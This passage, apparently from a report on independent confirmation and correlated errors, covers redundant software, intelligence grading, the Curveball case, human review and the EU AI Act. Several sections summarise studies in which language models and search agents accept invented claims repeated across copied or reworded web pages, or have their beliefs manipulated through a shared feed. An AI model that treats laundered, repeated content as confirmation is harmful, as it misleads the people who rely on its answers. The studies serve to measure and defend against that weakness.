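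Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. Across every possible group of three programs, a group failed in 131 tests on average, while a single program failed in 387. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. The groups that failed at all averaged about 416 failures, close to the average for the other flawed programs on their own. Voting almost eliminated the damage from the worst program, but when two programs in a group had the same fault, they outvoted the correct one.

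A larger test had similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. The share fell below 30 per cent when a single model wrote all the programs.

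Some systems run only two programs, so they can detect a disagreement but not settle it by vote. Knight and Leveson mention the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, whose control system disconnects if its two programs continue to differ by more than a set amount, and the crew then uses backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. These designs depend on having a safe way to stop, and stopping has its own drawbacks.

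Engineers cannot practically measure whether two programs fail independently when joint failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs should fail together no more than once in a billion hours, a test would have to run for more than 100,000 years, on average, to see one such failure. Designers can only argue from how people wrote the programs, and Butler and Finelli did not think such arguments were strong enough to justify assuming independence.

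### Grading intelligence reports

Intelligence services have tried to build independent confirmation into how they grade reports. The Admiralty code, in use since the 1940s, gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its content. In the US Army's version, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, an A means the source has a history of complete reliability, and a 1 means the information is logical, fits what else is known, and is confirmed by independent sources. Because the two grades are separate, a report from an unknown informant can earn F1, and an unlikely story from a trusted informant can still get a low credibility grade.

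Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number separately. Experiments since the 1960s suggest that they often don't, since they rarely pair a good letter with a poor number or the reverse. Researchers disagree about which grade influences the other. Readers also have to interpret the grades. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 analysts and 175 non-experts how accurate and useful they found reports with various combinations of grades.

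A reader who treats B2 as two reasons for confidence is counting the source's reputation twice if the officer gave the report a 2 mainly because its source is a B. The code also doesn't record how the source learned something, so two reports marked B2 may trace back to the same person without the grades showing it.

### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi who arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999 and came to the attention of German intelligence. He described mobile laboratories in which Iraq was supposedly making biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan. The Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA could not confirm his story and could not interview him until a year after the United States invaded Iraq in 2003.

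In the late 1990s, American intelligence analysts estimated that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002, they concluded in a new estimate that it had them. That change relied primarily on Curveball, according to passages from a presidential commission's report collected by 911plus. The commission called the conclusion "based almost exclusively on information obtained" from him, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. After the invasion, inspectors found no evidence of mobile production facilities, according to the WMD Commission.

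Some officials thought they had confirmation. In December 2002, an assistant to the CIA's deputy director wrote of "Confirmation/replication of the described design by U.S. contractors (it works)", according to a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists. The arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg later concluded that nobody had replicated anything and that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings (Aftergood, 2006, *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs*).

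Even a working replica would have been poor corroboration, because the design came from Curveball. It would have shown that such a laboratory could exist. Both an honest witness and a liar with some technical knowledge would have described a workable design, so the likelihood ratio was probably not far above 1.

The story then spread through people who seemed to be separate authorities. President George W. Bush referred to the laboratories in at least four speeches and statements before the war, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented drawings of them to the United Nations, and other world leaders repeated the charge. Someone following the news could have counted several governments in agreement, though the story came from one informant. This is circular reporting, in which a single claim looks confirmed because it arrives by different routes. CIA critics had questioned Curveball's reliability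 before the war, but the commission found that nobody had told Powell.

One way to test an apparent confirmation is to ask whether it would exist even if the original source had lied. The speeches and the contractors' drawings would have existed even if Curveball had lied, but there would have been no photograph of a laboratory taken by someone who had found it without his help.

A shared expectation can also lead analysts to misread separate pieces of evidence in the same direction, for example if they all assume that Iraq is hiding weapons. The commission blamed poor vetting of the informant, but in another passage on 911plus it also criticised analysts' readiness to believe whatever fitted their theories.

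### AI models that make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts an AI model's answer can put the same question to another company's model in seconds. This helps more if the two models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice questions and more than 350 models. In one collection, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In another, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

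Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared companies and designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a second good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best model alone. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote could not show which one. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, though some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect more agreement than random choice would produce.

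*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for correlated sources to nine models from seven families that judged whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.99 per cent for nine equally accurate independent judges.

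Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer to questions on which people often disagree, so some of the models' errors are debatable. An older study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and the test was at fault in six of them.

Forecasting is less open to this objection because events eventually show which forecasts were right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the same formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

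Most of these results come from older models, and the exact figures will change. But using a different type of AI may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised models for grading work and found that their errors were correlated too. AI agents can also share a document collection or search tool, in addition to their training. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such agents may supply much less independent information than you would expect from their number.

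### Whether search agents look for independent confirmation

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, all of which an automatic checker had already marked correct. The assistant was fairly good at finding additional pages but much worse at finding independent sources. The main claim had no valid citation in 23 answers and a single source in only four. Another 85 answers, a third of the total, cited several pages that did not have independent origins, and 32 overlooked a conflict between sources.

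Someone looking for a second source can easily find a copy of the first by accident. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found near-copies at other outlets for 18.9 per cent of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. Most matches came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner or syndicated material. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many of the articles that would have matched.

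They then tested how models react to copies, using false claims about invented people so that the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Llama 3.2, a small open model, accepted 6 per cent of the claims after one report and 71 per cent after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a larger open model, acceptance rose from 21 to 90 per cent. Acceptance fell again with ten copies, so more copies did not always increase it. Adding a note that the reports were reprints of one story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims with the note, but without it accepted all of them if the three reports were worded differently.

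Rewording seems to be persuasive in general. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6 per cent of cases when different documents contradicted its answer, and in 76.5 per cent when paraphrases of a single document did. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition could overturn models' usual preference for more credible sources. Instructions to consider credibility reduced the effect but did not remove it.

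Stronger models do better, though not always for the right reason. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of five web pages that all repeated one invented claim. Every page ultimately relied on the same weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96 per cent of cases. The other five did so in at most 5 per cent, and still accepted most claims backed by independent primary records.

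Jiao and colleagues then rewrote all the pages in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed whether there were one or two origins. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims with a shared origin and 93 of 100 with independent origins. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had accepted none of the weak claims in the main test, now accepted 53 with a shared origin and 62 with independent origins. It had mostly been reacting there to how unreliable the forum post sounded. Only three of the twelve models responded strongly to the citations.

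A model may also recognise the problem and then fail to account for it in its answer. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it identified the weak origin in 97 of 100 cases. But when it had to answer from its own written summary of the pages, it called the claim established in 76 cases. Attaching its earlier verdict to the summary as a label reduced this to 3. Such labels are useful in systems where one agent reads the sources and another writes the answer, but only if the verdict is right, because the models nearly always followed wrong labels too.

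Having several agents review the answer is not a substitute for a second source. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even when they took a majority vote or when another model with access to the original material judged the result.

Telling a model to count each source only once can discard real evidence. A second reading from the same thermometer adds information if part of the error is random. Shao and colleagues gave current models six reports, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65 per cent of the time. Three reports from one source were worth one report if they were exact copies, and three if they shared only a source label and erred independently. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports were worth 1.7.

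Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count the reports once almost perfectly. When the reports were independent, this moved their probabilities about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square error) away from the correct ones. Applying the rule to perfectly weighed evidence would have produced almost exactly the same error, which implies that both models had weighed the evidence nearly perfectly before they received the instruction. The instruction helped the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were copies and hurt it when they were independent.

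In that experiment, the prompt included how strongly the reports depended on each other. A search agent has to work this out, and comparing texts is becoming a poor way to do it. Metales and colleagues' software recognised 92 per cent of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and final third, but none of the 600 versions that three AI models had reworded. A different test, which looks for names missing from the earlier article, caught most of the reworded versions but only 17 per cent of real derivative news stories.

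## Human review: what people catch and what they miss

Many organisations have a person approve or reject an automated system's output before it takes effect. They hope she will catch whatever signatures, limits and second sources have let through. Four premises support that hope:

- She knows something about the case that the system does not.
- Her mistakes differ from the system's.
- She has time to look.
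- She has the power to stop the decision.

### What a reviewer can tell from the screen

A reviewer can sometimes find a flaw in a system's reasoning using only the system's own data, but a false input is harder to find that way. Suppose a pharmacist approves payments for vaccine deliveries, and her screen shows only a clerk's false entry for 400 doses, which looks like any true entry. If she queries 5 per cent of the true entries that look like this, she will also query 5 per cent of the false ones. Her hit rate equals her false-alarm rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her approval is no evidence that the vaccines exist, however much time or skill she has.

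The argument applies only to a well-made falsehood. Libicki's hope in 1995 that people would weed out phony data is reasonable for crude forgeries. The pharmacist may also remember that the refrigerator holds only 300 doses, or that a flood had closed the road that day. True and false entries then look different to her because she has information that did not come through the clerk. If her employer moves the job to a distant office, the new reviewer will see the same screen but probably won't know how much the refrigerator holds.

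### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers may not use independent evidence even when it is in front of them. In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this with a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

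The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41 per cent), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3 per cent). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions (65 per cent), although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

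On average, the students thought the computer aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, so excessive faith in it does not explain their errors well. Those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the instruments, which suggests that they had stopped looking.

The aid was still useful overall. Students with it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. On the 88 events where the aid was right, the figures were 83 and 72. The aid therefore added about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about 6 where it failed. That is a good result for someone who wants the best average performance, but not for an organisation that employs people specifically to catch the aid's failures.

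Professionals make these errors too. Aviation Today (2000) reported that in a related simulation, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. But 65 per cent is probably too high as a general estimate for people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. The four without such evidence all tested experts on realistic tasks. When experts doing such tasks did show automation bias, the evidence was much weaker.

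The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens require one click to agree and a written explanation to disagree, so their design may create some of the bias towards accepting AI suggestions.

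### When overriding a system makes things worse

A reviewer also has to leave correct decisions alone. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 100 are wrong. If a reviewer overturns 60 of the wrong decisions and 1 per cent of the correct ones, she fixes 60 errors but creates 99 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 139.

Let *b* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *h* the share of those that she overturns, and *f* the share of right decisions that she overturns. If every reversal turns a wrong decision into a right one or the other way round, review reduces the number of errors only when

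*hb* > *f*(1 − *b*).

In the example, *f* would have to be below about 0.6 per cent, or below 0.06 per cent if the system errs once in 1,000 decisions. A less accurate reviewer may still be worth having if a needless intervention, such as opening a suitcase, causes little trouble and a missed error does serious harm.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Compared with the better of the two, the combinations tended to do worse on decisions and better where people alone had outperformed the AI. The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but if the pattern still holds, a reviewer can add less as systems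 improve, unless she has information that they lack.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals an organisation might have for oversight. A person can take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or work with it so well that together they outperform either alone. The last is the most demanding. A safeguard against false inputs mainly needs error detection, so it can be worthwhile even when the person and the system together are no more accurate than the better of the two alone.

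### Why a second reviewer may add little

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 per cent of false inputs. If their errors are independent, both miss only 9 per cent. Now let the second reviewer see the first one's approval, accept it without looking in 80 per cent of cases, and check properly in the rest. Both now miss

0.3 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.258,

or about 26 per cent. The organisation has doubled its staff costs and removed about a seventh of the misses.

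Skitka tested pairs in a second experiment, with 48 students working alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but the pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than the students working alone. The second student also had multiplication problems to solve, so this wasn't an ideal test of a reviewer whose only job is to review. Skitka's report mentions an older experiment in which people spotting brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. People often try less hard when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing.

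In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two ways to organise a second review. In a sequential review, one person decides and another confirms or challenges the decision. In a parallel review, two people judge the case without knowing each other's verdicts. The EDPS thinks sequential review suits decisions that allow time for reflection, and that parallel review reduces the influence of the first judgment.

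A parallel review stops the second person from copying the first, but both can still err for the same reason. If the clerk's entry is wrong, two pharmacists who read it separately will probably both approve it. It would be better for one to read the entry and the other to count the boxes.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

Reviewers of a reliable system spend nearly all their time looking at correct outputs, which can make them more likely to miss the rare errors. In simulated baggage screening, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

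A change in how much evidence people demand could produce figures like these. Suppose a screener rates how suspicious each bag looks. Harmless bags average 0 on her scale and bags with weapons average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. She reports any bag that scores above a threshold. The table shows the results for 10,000 bags, of which 100 contain weapons.

| Threshold | Weapons missed | Harmless bags reported | Total errors |
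|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 7 | 661 | 668 |
| 2.5 | 31 | 61 | 92 |

Her eyesight is equally good in both rows. When she demands more evidence, she misses four times as many weapons but makes far fewer mistakes in total. She has adapted sensibly to a job in which nearly every suspicion is wrong, but a missed weapon matters much more than an unnecessary search.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that such shifts in the threshold explain most of the effect, while people's ability to tell targets from other things changes little. In experiments they describe on road hazards and abnormal blood cells, rarity made people less willing to report a target only when they received feedback on their answers. A reviewer who keeps learning that her suspicions were unfounded may therefore become more likely to miss a real error.

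More time does not necessarily help people find rare targets. Wolfe and his colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback increased the detection of rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms.

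Too little time can make review useless. The EDPS gives the example of social media moderators who have seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. In that time, a moderator can check the post against a rule but can't find out whether a video shows the event its caption describes.

### Reviewers without the power to say no

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups, each entitled to different help. Advisers had the formal authority to override it. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisers had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

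Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and often sent out debt notices when the two differed. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets for volume, and many employees processed notices without proper review. Their employer treated a discrepancy between the two sources as proof of debt when it should have been a reason to investigate.

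Reviewers may also share their employer's priorities. The EDPS describes European Commission research with 1,400 professionals who made hiring or lending decisions. Those who received AI recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A reviewer whose bonus depends on approving loans is unlikely to closely question an applicant's stated income.

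### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He collected 41 documents on human oversight, including laws, proposals and guidelines. Twenty restrict decisions made without human involvement, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

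Green argues first that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. A token reviewer is enough to get round a ban on fully automated decisions. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. American judges, for example, frequently overrode algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Policies on "meaningful" review tend to add explanations of how the algorithm works, but several experiments found that explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

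He also concludes from this that if review does not work but everyone believes it does, officials feel falsely secure and adopt systems they would otherwise have rejected. Such review also shifts blame from the software to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect face match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

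Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin court ruling that let judges consult risk scores at sentencing. The court upheld a sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green asks why judges should consult a score if it can never change a sentence.

Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, so his argument is somewhat less damaging to the review of false inputs. A pharmacist can check whether a delivery arrived, but a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime. Green also mentions a study of child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their algorithm's errors, possibly because they knew things about the families that were missing from the score. But some of his examples do concern facts, such as whether two images show the same person. Police in London judged face matches to be correct at three times the actual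 rate.

He would still allow oversight, but he would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of review works, and to obtain public approval before using it. Shifting the burden of proof to the agency seems right for high-stakes systems, since an agency that has never measured how well its reviewers perform has little basis for relying on them.

### Designing review that works

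The EDPS accepts much of this criticism. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) warns that oversight is no "silver bullet" and that a system that needs frequent human correction should not be in use. The EDPS asks whether organisations limit reviewers' workload, free them from other tasks, and let them stop the whole system without fear of reprisal. For high-stakes decisions, it asks for more than one independent reviewer and a procedure for settling disagreements.

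These measures cover time and power fairly well but do less to give the reviewer independent knowledge. The checklist recommends confidence scores and plain-language explanations, but a system produces both from its input. If the input is false, the system may report high confidence and give a clear explanation of the wrong answer. No item on the checklist covers whether a reviewer can get information about the case from outside the system. The right of appeal comes closest, because the person whose income or identity is in question usually knows the truth, but an appeal often comes after the harm.

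An easy improvement is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification and then saw advice. One group switched to wrong advice 9.0 per cent of the time and the other 3.9 per cent. Skitka's students, who saw the aid's instruction first, followed wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time. The studies used different tasks and counting methods, so the order may explain only part of the gap. Deciding first also doesn't help if the reviewer and the system rely on the same false data.

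Training reviewers has mixed results. In Skitka's second experiment, students who learned about automation bias followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. No form of training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which matters because false inputs seldom come with a warning.

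Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried making airline pilots accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, but pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" expected signals that had not appeared, so a reviewer's account of what she checked may be unreliable.

Planted test cases can both raise vigilance and measure it. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, studied the principle with 102 students who looked for a letter T among 12 similar shapes. Each student did two sessions of 250 ordinary trials, a tenth of which contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials through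 one session, all with a T and all followed by the answer. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials in that session than in the other, without a significant rise in false alarms.

In a further experiment with two kinds of target, planting targets mainly improved detection of the kind that the researchers planted more often. An airport that plants only guns in its tests may therefore do little to help its screeners find explosives, and an attacker has good reason to choose something unlike the planted items.

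Planting tests at this rate also adds a lot of work. The extra trials raised the share containing a T from 10 to 25 per cent. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* puts the incidence of breast cancer in Australia at about 115 in 100,000, so reaching 25 per cent in breast screening would take one planted scan for every three real ones. A lower rate may be enough, but the same paper found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

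Planted cases are hard to replace as a measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Organisations often count how frequently reviewers override the system, and the EDPS report mentions a Spanish domestic-violence tool whose recommendations police followed in 95 per cent of cases. But a very low override rate could mean an excellent system or inattentive reviewers, as DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out. With planted errors, the organisation knows the right answer. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, her true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67 and 89 per cent.

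*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts simple checklists with costly experiments on whether oversight works. A sensible compromise would be to use checklists for low-risk systems and require measured detection rates for those in which a single missed error could kill someone.

Some falsehoods can be detected only by comparing many cases. Gaube and colleagues recommend a layer of oversight for patterns over days or weeks, in addition to people who review single outputs. The pharmacist cannot tell from one entry that a delivery is fictitious. An auditor who compares a year of recorded deliveries with the number of patients vaccinated might see that thousands of doses are missing, and could then stop the next payment, though not the first.

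### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026.

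The article therefore gives weight to the power to intervene, but it sets no minimum time for review and doesn't require evidence from outside the system. It sensibly requires reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, but in Skitka's experiment such awareness reduced only one of the two kinds of error.

The rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is stricter. An organisation may act on a match only if at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it considers it disproportionate. These are among the uses where a mistake could be most serious. One of the two people may be the system's operator, according to an explanatory passage of the Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

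The article also does not require the two people to use different evidence. Suppose a database contains a photograph filed under the wrong name. Two officers separately compare it with a camera image and correctly agree that both show the same man. They then detain the innocent person whose name is on the file. To catch this error, one of them would have to check the name against another record, such as a passport.

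None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first group was due to comply by 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days before that deadline postponed it, according to the National Law Review.

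## Acting, waiting or stopping when sources disagree

A check is useful only if its result can change the decision and arrives in time to do so. Suppose a plant operator has heard one gas alarm and is thinking of waiting to see whether a second detector goes off. If she would keep the plant running whatever the second detector did, she gains nothing by waiting. To know whether it could change her decision, she must decide how sure of a leak she needs to be before she shuts the plant down.

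### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *w* the cost of wrongful action (acting on a false report) and *m* the cost of wrongful inaction (ignoring a true one). Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w*, because it is a mistake only if the report is false. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pm*. Acting is therefore cheaper when *pm* > (1 − *p*)*w*, which means when

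*p* > *w* / (*w* + *m*).

If a needless shutdown of the plant does 100 units of harm and an ignored leak does 1,000, the threshold for shutting down is a leak probability of 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent.

By the earlier calculation, one alarm means a 1 per cent chance of a leak, so the operator should keep the plant running. If two independent alarms sound, the chance is 49.5 per cent and she should shut it down, even though about half of these shutdowns will be unnecessary. If the detectors share a faulty power supply, the chance after two alarms is only 4.5 per cent, so she should keep the plant running.

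Her cost estimates may be rough, which matters more for the two alarms that share a supply than for two independent ones. If an ignored leak cost 3,000 units, the threshold would fall to about 3 per cent, and the alarms with the shared supply would justify a shutdown. Two independent alarms would justify one unless a needless shutdown cost almost as much as an ignored leak.

### What waiting is worth

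By the same figures, an operator who waits for detector B after detector A sounds can rule out most false alarms, though fewer when the detectors share a power supply. Of every 10,099 alarms from A, 99 are real and 10,000 are false. An independent B also sounds for 98 of the real leaks and 100 of the false alarms. With the shared power supply, it sounds for 2,080 of the false alarms.

| What the operator does after A sounds | Needless shutdowns | Leaks ignored | Average cost per alarm from A |
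|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always keeps running | 0 | 99 | 9.8 |
| Always shuts down | 10,000 | 0 | 99.0 |
| Shuts down if an independent B also sounds | 100 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Shuts down if a B with the shared supply also sounds | 2,080 | 1 | 20.7 |

Without B, her best choice is to keep running, at an average cost of 9.8. An independent B cuts this to 1.1, so waiting for B is worth about 8.7 units. If B shares A's power supply, obeying B would more than double her costs. Her best choice is then to keep running whatever B does, so waiting for B is worth nothing.

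These values assume that waiting adds no cost. If gas escapes in the meantime, the delay adds a cost for each of the 98 real leaks that B confirms. The saving of 88,000 units over all 10,099 alarms disappears once that cost reaches about 900 units per leak. Waiting is harder to justify when the first report is strong enough to act on. If A's alarm alone meant a 50 per cent chance of a leak, the operator should wait for an independent B only if the delay would cost less than about 90 units per leak. Officers who receive a missile warning may have only minutes before waiting does more harm than good.

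Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to test a patient before treating her. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower one, a doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one she should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only in between, where its result could change what she does. Similarly, an independent detector B that costs nothing to consult is worth consulting when the chance of a leak is between about 0.1 and 91 per cent. With the shared power supply, that range narrows to about 2 to 89 per cent. A's alarm leaves only a 1 per cent chance of a leak at this plant, so the flawed detector is useless here. It would be worth consulting at a plant where A's alarm left a 5 per cent chance.

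### Four default actions

A second report may arrive too late or contradict the first, so designers have to choose a default action in advance. Most defaults are some version of carrying on, holding the last good value, handing over to a person, or shutting down.

Carrying on means disregarding the doubtful report and continuing the current action. This is safe if the chance of danger is below the action threshold, as it is after one gas alarm. Conflict between reports alone does not make it safe. For example, an ambulance driver who hears conflicting reports about whether a bridge is flooded should not keep driving towards it.

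A system can respond to a suspicious reading by ignoring it and using the last good value for a while. This works for brief glitches in quantities that change slowly, but if the system holds the value too long, it creates an out-of-date input of its own. An aircraft flying in a straight line at 250 metres a second is 300 metres from its last known position after 1.2 seconds and 15 kilometres away after a minute.

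The software also needs a safe way to start accepting readings again. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying off Western Australia had three units that each supplied its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its computers normally averaged the first two values. If either differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. According to ATSB's *In-flight upset*, the Australian investigators' report, this method was very effective but could not handle several false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Such spikes from one unit made the computers push the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*.

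The computers had enough information from the other two units to identify the wrong value, but used that information badly. ATSB (2011) records that Airbus later redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit could not affect it.

Handing over to a person is safe if she has time to understand the problem, a way to correct it and instruments she can trust. A sudden handover may give her none of these, especially if the fault that disrupted the software has also affected her display.

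Shutting down is safe if the system has a harmless stopped state, as a train does when it waits at a red signal. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, but it may be able to fly without one function, so designers have to decide how much to shut down as well as when. The Boeing 737 MAX originally relied on its pilots to deal with a false reading. Boeing later changed the default to shutting down two automatic functions.

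### How one sensor brought down two aircraft

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and farther forward. This made the control column feel lighter than American rules allow in some unusual situations, such as near a stall (when the angle of attack is so large that the wings lose lift). To fix this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack is too high, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operates only when the pilots are flying manually with the flaps up.

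The aircraft has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS originally relied on only one of them. The unit that passes on the readings marks them as valid unless it detects an electrical fault. A bent or miscalibrated sensor has no electrical fault, so the unit marks its wrong readings as valid too. The FAA (2020), the American regulator, calls these readings "valid erroneous" data, a term close in meaning to "accurate-but-false input" in this report.

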